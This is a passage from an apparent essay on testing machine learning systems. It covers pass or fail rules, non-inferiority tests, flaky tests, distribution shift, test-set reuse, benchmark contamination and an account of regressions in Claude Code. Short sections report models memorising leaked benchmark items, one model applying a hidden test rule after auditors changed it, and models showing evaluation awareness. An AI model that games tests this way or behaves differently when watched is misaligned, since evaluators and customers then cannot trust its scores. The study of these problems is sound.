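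Fixing the random seeds and using deterministic kernels can make a training run exactly repeatable. But a company usually retrains because it has new data, and even a few new examples can lead training to a different solution. Editing code is more predictable, because a programmer who changes one line can usually tell which parts of the program it will affect.

Other runs also matter when a company chooses between training methods, because it is then judging the method rather than one trained model. Cost often limits how many runs it can try. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used single runs for its main experiments because of cost, and trained extra seeds only as a check.

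Even if a company will never retrain a model, training a few extra copies can show which behavior its test set barely measures. Suppose ten copies of a phishing filter agree on nearly all the test emails but disagree about emails in Portuguese. The test results then give little evidence of how the shipped filter handles Portuguese, so the company should test that filter on Portuguese emails directly.

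A company with several runs may also want to ship the one with the highest score, but whether this helps depends on the model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each and estimated that the true standard deviation between runs was 2.08 points for the larger one and 0.21 for the smaller. Picking the best run would therefore help with the larger model, but with the smaller one it would mostly select a run that scored well by luck. In both cases the highest score is likely to be too high, so the company should test the chosen model again on examples it did not use to choose it.

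## Setting a pass or fail rule for a variable system

A company that has measured its new chatbot's accuracy, with an error bar, still has to decide whether to release it. In unit testing, every test must pass. That rule suits part of a machine learning project, but applying it to the chatbot's answers would block most releases.

### Tests that can stay exact

The code around a model has a specification, so ordinary unit tests work on it. With many tokenisers (programs that cut text into tokens), turning a sentence into tokens and back should return the same sentence. Code that loads and shuffles labelled emails should keep each label with its email. *How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* adds checks that its Titanic model returns one prediction per passenger, that each prediction lies between 0 and 1, and that no passenger appears in both the training data and the test set.

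Two more tests catch faults in the training code before a long run. A training step on a few examples should lower the model's error on those examples, provided the step is small enough not to overshoot. A model should also be able to memorise a tiny data set. The Titanic code tests this with ten labelled rows of numbers, and the model must reproduce every label. Memorising is a defect in a finished model, but a model that can't memorise ten rows probably has a bug, such as weights that the training program never updates.

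Tests of output shape can use random weights, which avoids downloading the real ones. Other tests need the actual model, for example to check what each output class means. Yan mentions two models, from Google and Meta, that classify whether one text is consistent with another. "Consistent" is class 1 in Google's model and class 2 in Meta's, so code written for one would give wrong results with the other.

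In 2017, Eric Breck and colleagues at Google collected checks like these in The ML Test Score, a list of 28 tests covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for automating it. The final score was the lowest of the four section totals, so thorough monitoring could not make up for untested data.

### Numerical tolerance

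A test that compares decimal numbers needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the expected value that it still accepts. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, and a relative tolerance is a share of the expected value. NumPy, a Python library for working with arrays of numbers, combines them. Its `assert_allclose` function accepts a number if

|actual − expected| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |expected|

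Here is a comparison of two arrays of three numbers, with an absolute tolerance of 0.001, a relative tolerance of 0.1%, or both:

| Expected | Actual | Absolute only | Relative only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000.5 | fails | passes | passes |
| 1 | 1.0005 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0 | 0.0001 | passes | fails | passes |

An absolute tolerance that suits small numbers is too strict for large ones, while a relative tolerance allows no error when the expected value is 0.

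Approximate checks are common. *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) counted 3,166 of them in 20 projects, and about half used a single TensorFlow function similar to NumPy's.

Some programmers distrust tolerances because a developer can make any failing test pass by raising the tolerance. A reader commenting on Yan's article makes a similar complaint about tests of random results. Tight limits cause meaningless failures that people learn to ignore, loose limits no longer check anything, and a limit in between has both problems.

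Whether a test can allow for rounding errors and still catch a bug depends on how large those errors are compared with the bug's effect. Suppose a function should average 1,000 similar positive numbers but skips the last one, which makes the result about 0.1% too low. In BF16, rounding the result can change it by up to 0.4%, so a test that allows for rounding will miss the bug. In FP32, rounding errors are far smaller, so the test can use a tolerance of 0.01% and will catch it.

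When code runs only at low precision, a tester can compare many of its outputs with a more precise calculation. Rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out in the average, but this bug lowers every result, so it lowers the average too. The objection therefore holds for a tolerance that somebody raised until the test passed, but it is much weaker against one based on the known size of the rounding error.

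### A pass mark and its two errors

Suppose a company keeps 200 old cases that its chatbot must continue to handle, and the chatbot gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If the cases are independent, all 200 will pass in only 37% of test runs (0.995²⁰⁰). A rule that every case must pass would block most releases even if the chatbot had not got worse.

Allowing up to three failures fixes that, since the unchanged chatbot would then pass the test 98% of the time. If its success rate fell to 97%, it would pass the test only 15% of the time. But a single case that had stopped working could go unnoticed among the three allowed failures. The company can find it by rerunning the failed cases, because a broken case will fail again, while one that failed by chance almost never will.

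For ordinary questions, where more mistakes are acceptable, companies often use a pass mark such as "at least 90% on 200 cases". This rule can also give the wrong result. A chatbot whose true accuracy is exactly 90% will fail about 44% of the time, by getting fewer than 180 cases right. A chatbot whose true accuracy is 85% will pass about 3% of the time.

| Pass mark | Chatbot at 90% fails | Chatbot at 85% passes |
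|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 (90%) | 44% | 3% |
| 175 of 200 (87.5%) | 10% | 19% |
| 439 of 500 (87.8%) | 5% | 4% |

Lowering the pass mark on the same 200 cases reduces one error and increases the other. Only more cases can reduce both. To choose the number, the company has to settle three things:

1. The accuracy that is good enough to release, here 90%.
2. The accuracy that is too low to release, here 85%. Between the two, it accepts either verdict.
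3. How often it will tolerate each error, here 5%.

Chance moves a score by more than 1.645 standard errors in a given direction about 5% of the time. The pass mark should therefore be at least 1.645 standard errors above 85% and at least 1.645 below 90%. Both fit if the number of cases n is at least

n = ((1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / (0.90 − 0.85))² ≈ 467

The last row of the table shows this number rounded up to 500. A narrower gap of 2.5 points, where 87.5% is too low, would require about 1,720 cases.

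The best pass mark here is below the 90% accuracy the company wants. If 90% were instead the lowest accuracy it could accept, the same method would give a pass mark above 90%, and a chatbot's accuracy would have to be well above that mark for it to pass reliably.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies this reasoning to updates of AI agents. It compares the pass rates of the old and new versions, using a significance test and the smallest drop the team considers important. It calculates the number of runs needed from that drop and the two error rates.

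### Non-inferiority tests

A company replacing a chatbot might block the new one only if it is significantly worse than the old one. This rule makes small tests easier to pass. With 20 questions, almost no difference is statistically significant, so nearly every replacement would pass.

A non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials, reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the replacement is not unacceptably worse than the old model. The company first chooses a margin, the largest drop in score it would accept. It then calculates a 95% interval for the replacement's score minus the old model's score. The replacement passes only if the whole interval is above the negative of the margin. A test with too few questions gives a wide interval, which makes passing harder.

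In the earlier example of 500 questions, model B got ten more right than model A, and they disagreed on 50. The interval for the difference ran from −0.8 to +4.8 points. That didn't show that B was better, but it rules out a loss of 2 points, so B passes a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. If a cheaper model C got two fewer right than A, again with 50 disagreements, the interval would run from −3.2 to +2.4 points. C would not be significantly worse than A, but it would fail the test because it might be 3 points worse. If C is really as good as A, the company needs about 1,960 questions for an 80% chance that C passes.

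Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence of harm. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must follow policies, tested six variants on 15 tasks with a margin of 0.10 in average reward. Four variants failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Of two variants of the same configuration, one lost 0.133 and the other gained 0.133, which shows that 15 tasks can establish little.

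*CoVeR* (2026), which tries to reduce the number of checks a retrieval system makes, set a margin of 2 points before the full run, and its method passed. With a stricter margin of 1 point, the result on one benchmark, HotpotQA, was inconclusive because the test could not reliably detect a difference that small.

No formula can set the margin, because it is a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. Choosing it after seeing the results defeats its purpose, since a wide enough margin would let almost any replacement pass. Small losses can also accumulate. Five updates that each lose 1 point might all pass a test against the previous version, yet together leave the chatbot 5 points worse. Also comparing each update with one fixed older version would reveal this.

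### Flaky tests

A flaky test is one whose result changes although the code has not. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) reran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times and found 7,571 flaky ones, just under 1%. The most common cause was that a test's result depended on which tests had run before it. Most of the others involved network connections or random numbers.

Randomness matters more in machine learning projects. Dutta and colleagues searched 345 projects built on four machine learning and statistics libraries and found 75 reports or code changes that dealt with flaky tests. In 45 of these, the cause was randomness in the algorithm, usually during training. For example, one test trained a program to play a simple game and required an average score above 20. The program sometimes made random moves to learn, so it occasionally scored lower even though the code was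 correct. Five of the 75 involved floating-point arithmetic, and one involved Google's TPU chips.

Some developers made two repairs at once, so the table adds up to 79:

| Repair | All causes | Randomness in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the pass threshold | 15 | 14 |
| Correct the test | 13 | 2 |
| Fix the seed | 12 | 11 |
| Remove or disable the test | 10 | 5 |
| Rerun the test when it fails | 10 | 9 |
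| Correct the code under test | 9 | 0 |
| Change settings, such as the length of training | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 0 |

When the algorithm itself was random, developers never changed the code under test, which is unsurprising because the researchers used this category for randomness that belongs to the algorithm. But the nine code corrections show that occasional failures can come from real bugs. One such bug, in the GPyTorch project, was in how the code handled undefined numbers, and simply rerunning the test would have left it in place.

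Rerunning a failed test is easy, but it weakens the test. One test in the language library AllenNLP was set to run up to three times and pass if any run succeeded. If correct code fails such a test 10% of the time, it will fail three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But a bug that makes the test fail half the time would go undetected 87.5% of the time.

Failures also tend to come in groups. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests it studied failed in clusters with a shared cause, and that the average cluster had 13.5 tests. A single network fault could make a dozen tests fail at once. The calculation for the 200 cases assumed that failures were independent. If they cluster, all 200 cases may pass more than 37% of the time, but a bad run can have far more than three failures.

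### Choosing the bound from measurements

Adjusting the threshold was the most common repair, and developers often did it by guesswork. One test required a model's accuracy on deliberately misleading images to stay below 0.06. When the accuracy occasionally went higher, the developers raised the limit to 0.07.

*FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) chooses the limit from measurements. In its main example, a program draws random numbers that should follow a known distribution, and the test requires the distance between the sampled and known distributions to be below 0.1. The test failed on 17 of 500 runs of the same code. The largest distance observed was about 0.15, but a limit set there would ignore the chance of a more extreme run. With a limit of 1.0, the test would almost never fail but could miss real bugs.

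Researchers collected the distances from 100 runs and fitted a curve to the largest ones, a technique that hydrologists use to estimate rare floods. The curve implied that a correct program's distance would stay below 0.2 on 99.9% of runs. A million further samples were consistent with that estimate, and the project's developers adopted the new limit.

Of the 35 flaky tests the tool examined, it proposed a new limit for 19 and reruns for nine. For the other seven, the existing limit was already looser than the one it would have suggested. The method assumes that the current code is correct. If the code has a bug that increases the distance, the measured limit will allow for the bug.

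### Fixing the seed in a test

With a fixed seed, a developer can go back to an exact check. One test in PySyft, a machine learning library, originally trained a small model for six rounds and checked that its error had fallen. The test sometimes failed because the error hadn't. The developers set the seed to 42, reduced training to two rounds, and required the final error to equal 0.18085284531116486.

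That test stopped being flaky, but it now checks whether the program repeats the result of one earlier run rather than whether training achieved its goal. A harmless change, such as drawing the random numbers in a different order, would make it fail.

In *To Seed or Not to Seed?*, Dutta, Arunachalam and Misailovic (2022) studied 114 projects and found 461 tests that fail without a fixed seed. They call seeds a "workaround" that can hide bugs which appear only with other random numbers. For 42 of the tests, they tried alternatives such as changing the pass threshold or the training settings, and developers had accepted fixes for 19.

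*Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications* (2022), by contrast, lists uncontrolled randomness as a sign of poor code, because nobody can reproduce a failure without the seed, which makes debugging harder.

A project can use a fixed seed for the quick tests that run on every code change, and run the same tests each night with new seeds, recording each one. A nightly failure then shows that the result depends on the seed, and the developer can use the recorded seed to replay it exactly. The nightly version has to check a range, such as an error below some limit, because no exact value will hold for every seed.

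### Testing the rule on an unchanged system

Kaplan recommends running an A/A test, which compares a system with itself, so any alarm it raises is false. Repeating the test many times shows how often a release rule would block an update that changes nothing.

In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 school maths problems, at a temperature of 0.7. Scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs (22%), the scores differed by 3 points or more. A team that treated gaps that large as a sign of change would have raised ten false alarms. The later run scored lower in only four of those ten pairs, so a rule that flagged only drops would have raised four false alarms.

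A paired test on the individual problems raised no false alarms, but it could reliably detect only changes of about 8 points or more. An A/A test does not reveal this weakness, because a rule that approves every update would also raise no false alarms. The team therefore has to try its rule on a version it knows is worse, as LiveNerf did by substituting an older model. Arnob calculates that five runs of each problem would reduce the smallest detectable change to 3.6 points, and 500 problems with ten runs each would reduce it to 1.4.

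At temperature 0, five runs differed by at most 0.67 points, which is one problem out of 150. An A/A test measures only the kinds of variation it includes, and all of Arnob's runs used the same provider on the same day. A company that compares this month's score with last month's should also repeat its test on different days.

Arnob recommends fixing the decision rule in advance and running the old version alongside the new one as a control. If the provider's servers develop a fault, both versions' scores will fall, so the company won't blame the update.

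The timing of tests also has to change. Many teams use continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically whenever somebody changes the code. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI vs CI*, points out that a model on someone else's servers can change without triggering a run, so the last result still shows a pass while the product gets worse. He advises running the tests on a schedule and watching the trend in the results.

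### What official texts require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to test them before putting them on the market. Under Article 9, the tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Both requirements remain in the text as amended in July 2026, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces.

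The amendments delayed these duties. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original starting date as 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The word "probabilistic" allows for a high-risk system sometimes being wrong, and "prior" means a provider cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the score. But neither article gives a minimum accuracy, a number of test cases or an acceptable error rate for the test itself. A rule such as "at least 90% on 200 cases" seems to fit the wording, although it would reject a system whose true accuracy is exactly 90% almost half the time. Technical standards under the Act could supply the missing values.

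American guidance is voluntary and focuses on how to measure. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals and not generalising too far from the results, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, says that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective.

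A second NIST draft, from August 2026, leaves more of the choice to the organisation doing the testing. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on a standard test. An international network of government AI institutes published its own best practices in July, but NAAIMES (2026) excludes the interpretation of results from the document's scope. A company that follows this guidance will have better measurements, but must still set its own pass mark and decide which errors it can accept.

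## From the test set to the system in use

Suppose the company's new chatbot gets 90% of its test questions right and passes the release rule. The company would like to conclude that the chatbot will answer 90% of its customers' questions correctly. Even with a narrow error bar, that conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The test questions resemble the ones customers will ask.
2. The test questions did not shape the model.
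3. The system the company tested is the one its customers use.
4. The model behaves the same way in use as it does in a test.

The unit test for the sales tax function hardly depends on the first two. It checks the tax on a $50.00 purchase at 8%, and the result holds whatever customers buy. The test does depend on the third, because a shop can test one version of its code and run another.

### Do real inputs resemble the test inputs?

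Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a test and those the model receives in use. In the simplest case, only the proportions of different kinds of input change. The phishing filter described earlier classified 60% of Portuguese emails and 97% of the rest correctly, which gave about 95% accuracy overall when 5% of emails were in Portuguese. If the company opens an office in Lisbon and that share rises to 40%, accuracy falls to about 82% (0.6 × 97 + 0.4 × 60), even though the filter is the same. The company can predict this drop if it has measured accuracy on both groups, but it can't predict the effect of a kind of email missing from its test set.

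The right answer for a given input can also change. Once a payroll provider starts routing its links through a tracking service, a misleading link is weaker evidence of phishing than it was in the labelled emails. Attackers also rewrite emails that a filter blocks, so using the filter changes the emails it has to classify.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of a test are part of the claim it supports, rather than a qualification to add afterwards. If a developer has tested a self-driving car only on dry roads, the result applies only to dry roads, and a claim about snow needs more evidence.

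Accuracy can fall even when researchers try hard to avoid any shift in the data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets built to match those of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For ImageNet, the researchers took new photographs, uploaded in a similar period, from the same website as the originals and hired workers through the same service to check them. Every model did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The model with the highest original ImageNet score dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

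They split each drop into three parts. Let A(old test) and A(new test) be a model's two scores, and let A(old source) and A(new source) be the scores it would get on unlimited images of each kind. Then

A(old test) − A(new test) = [A(old test) − A(old source)] + [A(old source) − A(new source)] + [A(new source) − A(new test)]

The first bracket is the advantage a model gets from being adapted to the particular test images, the second is distribution shift, and the third is chance. Chance can't explain a drop of 11 points, because the 95% confidence interval for 10,000 new images is at most about ±1 point.

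Adaptation is also an unlikely explanation, because the later, better models lost slightly less on the new images. Developers had used the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, so if adaptation were the cause, later models should have lost more. The new score was roughly 1.11 times the old score minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point improvement on the old images came with an 11-point improvement on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The remaining explanation is distribution shift. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models got almost exactly their original scores.

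*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how the new images could have been unintentionally harder. Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the object in its label. But when only a few workers judge each image, a doubtful image can score as high as a clear one by chance. If the pool of new candidates contained more doubtful images, more of them would enter the new set, even though the measured averages matched. The data from a company's customers will usually differ from its test set in much more obvious ways.

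Recent models still lose accuracy when their inputs change. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a model that reads microscope images of tissue. The model was worse at telling tumours from normal tissue in images from other sites than in images from the site where it was deployed.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) compared two models on 89 programming tasks from a familiar benchmark, DeepSWE, and on altered versions from another, MaxxBench. The alterations were small, such as requiring lowercase filenames.

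| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

With 89 tasks, the size of each drop is uncertain by several points. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, like the new ImageNet images. Developers may also have tuned their models to the familiar versions, which would violate the second premise rather than the first.

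### Did the test set shape the model?

A programmer can run the sales tax test a thousand times a day and write code specifically to pass it. The test stays valid because $54.00 is the required answer. A programmer could cheat by returning 5400 cents whenever the price is 5000 cents, but a colleague who read the function would notice.

A test set is different because it is a sample. The company cares about its 500 questions mainly because they represent the many thousands that customers will ask. They are representative only if nobody has fitted the model to them, which can't be checked by reading the model's weights.

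Choosing a model by its test score is a mild form of fitting to the test set. If a company tries 100 versions of its chatbot, each with a true accuracy of 90% and unrelated errors, the best score on 500 questions will be about 93% by luck alone.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that standard corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the candidates don't depend on the test set. Developers usually look at the latest score before deciding what to try next, which can make the scores much more misleading than if they had chosen all the candidates in advance.

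As an extreme example, suppose the labels on 500 test emails are assigned by coin toss, so no filter can expect to beat 50% on new emails. A developer makes 1,000 filters that guess at random. The best one will score about 57% on the test set. If the developer reverses every filter that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will be right on roughly 87% of the test emails. The vote combines a little information about the labels from each test score, but it will still be right only half the time on new emails.

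### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy limits what each answer reveals about the test set, which statisticians also call a holdout set. The developer can study the training data freely but can reach the test set only through a program called Thresholdout:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its accuracy on the training set and the test set.
2. If the two are close, the program reports only that they agree. The developer already knew the training accuracy, so this reveals a single bit of information.
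3. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned quirks of the training examples. The program then returns a figure with random noise added, so that the answer depends very little on any one test example.

In the coin-toss example, a random filter scores close to 50% on both sets. With a threshold of 10 points, the program would nearly always report agreement, and the developer would not know which filters to reverse.

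Short answers help because they limit how many sequences of answers a developer could receive. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. If the developer's next analysis would be misleading with probability β after any one sequence fixed in advance, the overall probability of a misleading analysis is at most 1,024β. Ten exact scores on a 500-question test can come in about 10²⁷ sequences, so the same calculation gives almost no protection.

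Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided the number of overfitted models grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, identifies this cap on overfitted models as Thresholdout's limit. Thresholdout also requires someone to control access to the test set, so it can't protect a benchmark that anyone can download. Its guarantee applies to new examples from the same source, so it doesn't cover distribution shift.

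The coin-toss developer was exploiting the scores, but ordinary reuse of a test set may do much less harm. Recht and colleagues found little sign of damage from almost a decade of reuse on ImageNet. The number of images probably helped, since the standard error for 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 points for the company's 500 questions. I would worry more about a small private test set that a team consults after every change to its prompt.

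### When the questions enter the training data

A language model's training text may contain the test questions and their answers, because developers collect that text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks. This is called contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple check using a GSM8K problem that contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and continues with exactly the remaining words, it has very likely memorised the problem.

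*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter check on base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. It gives the model a few solved examples and one test question, then lets it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions and answers from the same test set that were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a typo, "examble", from one of the HumanEval programming problems.

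The last column below gives each model's average over 20 benchmarks after marking every reproduced example wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average without reproduced examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but the adjusted scores don't estimate what the models can do. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7%, though it could probably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The check also misses any question that a model learned in different words. Still, the table shows that ERNIE's lead may depend entirely on leaked examples.

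*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much exposure raises a score, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offers four choices, and the right one depends only on a private fact that the task doesn't reveal. Singh trained two adapted versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on every task. The models scored about 25% without the facts, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher with them.

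Rewording the tasks made little difference, with gains of 3.2 to 10.3 points. Even when Singh changed the names and structure of the data, gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points remained. These figures suggest that paraphrasing a leaked benchmark is not enough to make it clean, but they can't be used to correct scores on real benchmarks, where a model can often work out an answer it has never seen.

Hidden tests can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its tests check the range of each voice, although the instructions specify none. When researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A musician might guess the conventional ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro appeared to know hidden rules on 9 of the 63 tasks it tried to solve,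 compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. An automatic judge produced these counts and may have made mistakes. The paper also cites an audit in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it. A model that does this could also give the wrong result to a customer whose instructions differ from the benchmark's.

A company can avoid most contamination by writing questions based on recent customer conversations and keeping them private. Those questions will also be closer to what customers ask. The company should set some of them aside for a final check, because tuning prompts on the rest gradually makes their scores less trustworthy.

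### Is the tested system the one in use?

Two products built on the same model can score differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, which are stricter in Fable. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes a 5.1-point gap between their Terminal-Bench scores to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable customers therefore can't rely on a Mythos score to know how their product will perform.

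A product can also change after its makers have tested it. The decline in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 came from three changes with different dates:

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly cleared earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
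| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each affected a different share of users, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. When Anthropic began investigating in early March, neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problem.

The tests had correctly measured the effect of the first change. At medium effort, the model did slightly worse on most tasks but answered much faster, and at high effort it sometimes spent so long thinking that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic decided that the faster answers were worth the slightly worse results, but it had overestimated how much its customers valued speed. Users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose less effort for simple tasks.

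The second change was meant to save money. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy, or cache, of the text in a conversation, which makes the next request cheaper to process. They discard the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the server would have to process the whole conversation again anyway, so engineers decided to shorten it by removing the model's old reasoning:

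1. Instead of doing this once, the program set a flag that stayed on for the rest of the session, so every later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning.
2. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, that started a new turn and removed even the reasoning behind the current step.
3. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.
4. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

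The code passed unit tests, end-to-end tests, code reviews, automated verification and trials by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

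A unit test could have caught this bug by resuming an old session, taking two turns, and checking that the reasoning from the first was still there after the second. But somebody would have had to think of that case. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, along with related code from other parts of the system, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change was an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and about 100 words in final responses. Opus 4.7 tends to write long answers, and the limits were meant to shorten them. The damage went undetected through weeks of testing, until a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on just one of them. Such a drop can be due to chance, and Anthropic gives no error bar, but it appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic immediately reversed the change.

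Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

### Does the model behave the same way outside a test?

Recent models sometimes voice suspicion that someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November essay on Claude Mythos 5.2, says Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in a model's safety. The essay criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior.

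### Monitoring real use

A company can rely less on these premises if it also monitors the system in use, which means tracking its inputs, outputs and errors. If staff check a random sample of 500 real replies each month, the score has the same ±2.6-point interval as a test of 500 questions, but it measures the live system on real questions. The result applies only to that month, because the next month's questions may be different.

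Some errors are much harder to find this way. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails, the phishing filter quarantined 670 and missed 20 phishing emails among the 9,330 it delivered. Staff can quickly find the false alarms by checking the quarantine. But a random sample of 500 delivered emails would contain only about one missed phishing email, so measuring recall takes far more work. Complaints don't solve this, because employees fooled by an email may not know it.

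Teams often lack labels for recent cases or get them late, so they watch for changes in the inputs. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* recommends this as an early warning. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) object in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how the shift affects the model.

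Suppose the share of emails with misleading links rises from 5% to 20%. There may be a wave of phishing, which the filter is catching. Or an update may have broken the code that extracts links, in which case the filter is quarantining genuine emails. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change in older data with known labels, then scoring the model on that data. This estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

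An alarm about inputs is therefore a good reason to label some recent cases, but a poor substitute for labeling them. The alarm also won't go off if emails look the same as before but the right verdicts have changed.

### Gradual release and A/B experiments

In a gradual release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its customers, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. This tests the complete system on real inputs while limiting the harm a fault can do. Anthropic promised gradual releases for changes that might make Claude Code less intelligent, along with soak periods, in which a change runs for a set time before the release expands.

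A small release can easily miss a rare fault. If a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and a fault affects one in 10,000, a release to 1% of customers has about a 10% chance of exposing it on the first day (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). After full release, the fault would affect about ten conversations a day. Other faults take time to appear, however many customers have the release. The Claude Code bug could not appear until a session had been idle for over an hour, so even a release to every customer would not have revealed it within the first hour.

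Comparing this week's results with last week's can also mislead, because customers may have asked harder questions this week. An A/B experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning customers to the old or new version over the same period. Any change in the questions then affects both groups alike, so if their results differ by more than chance can explain, the new version must have caused the difference.

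A/B experiments usually need more data than a paired test, because each customer's question goes to only one version. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 90% to 92%, the company needs to check about 3,200 independent conversations per version. The paired test in the earlier example needed about 1,950 questions, with both models answering each one.

Companies rarely check that many replies, so they often compare measures that are easier to record, such as customers' ratings or how many customers ask for a human. These can miss the errors that matter most. A customer who gets a polite, confident answer with the wrong deadline for disputing a bill may rate it highly and discover the mistake after the experiment has ended.

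## How strong a guarantee a passed test can give

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...". Taken literally, the remark is too strong even for the ordinary programs he was writing about. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, Dijkstra allowed exceptions in the same text. For example, if a function accepts only a limited set of inputs, a tester can try them all.

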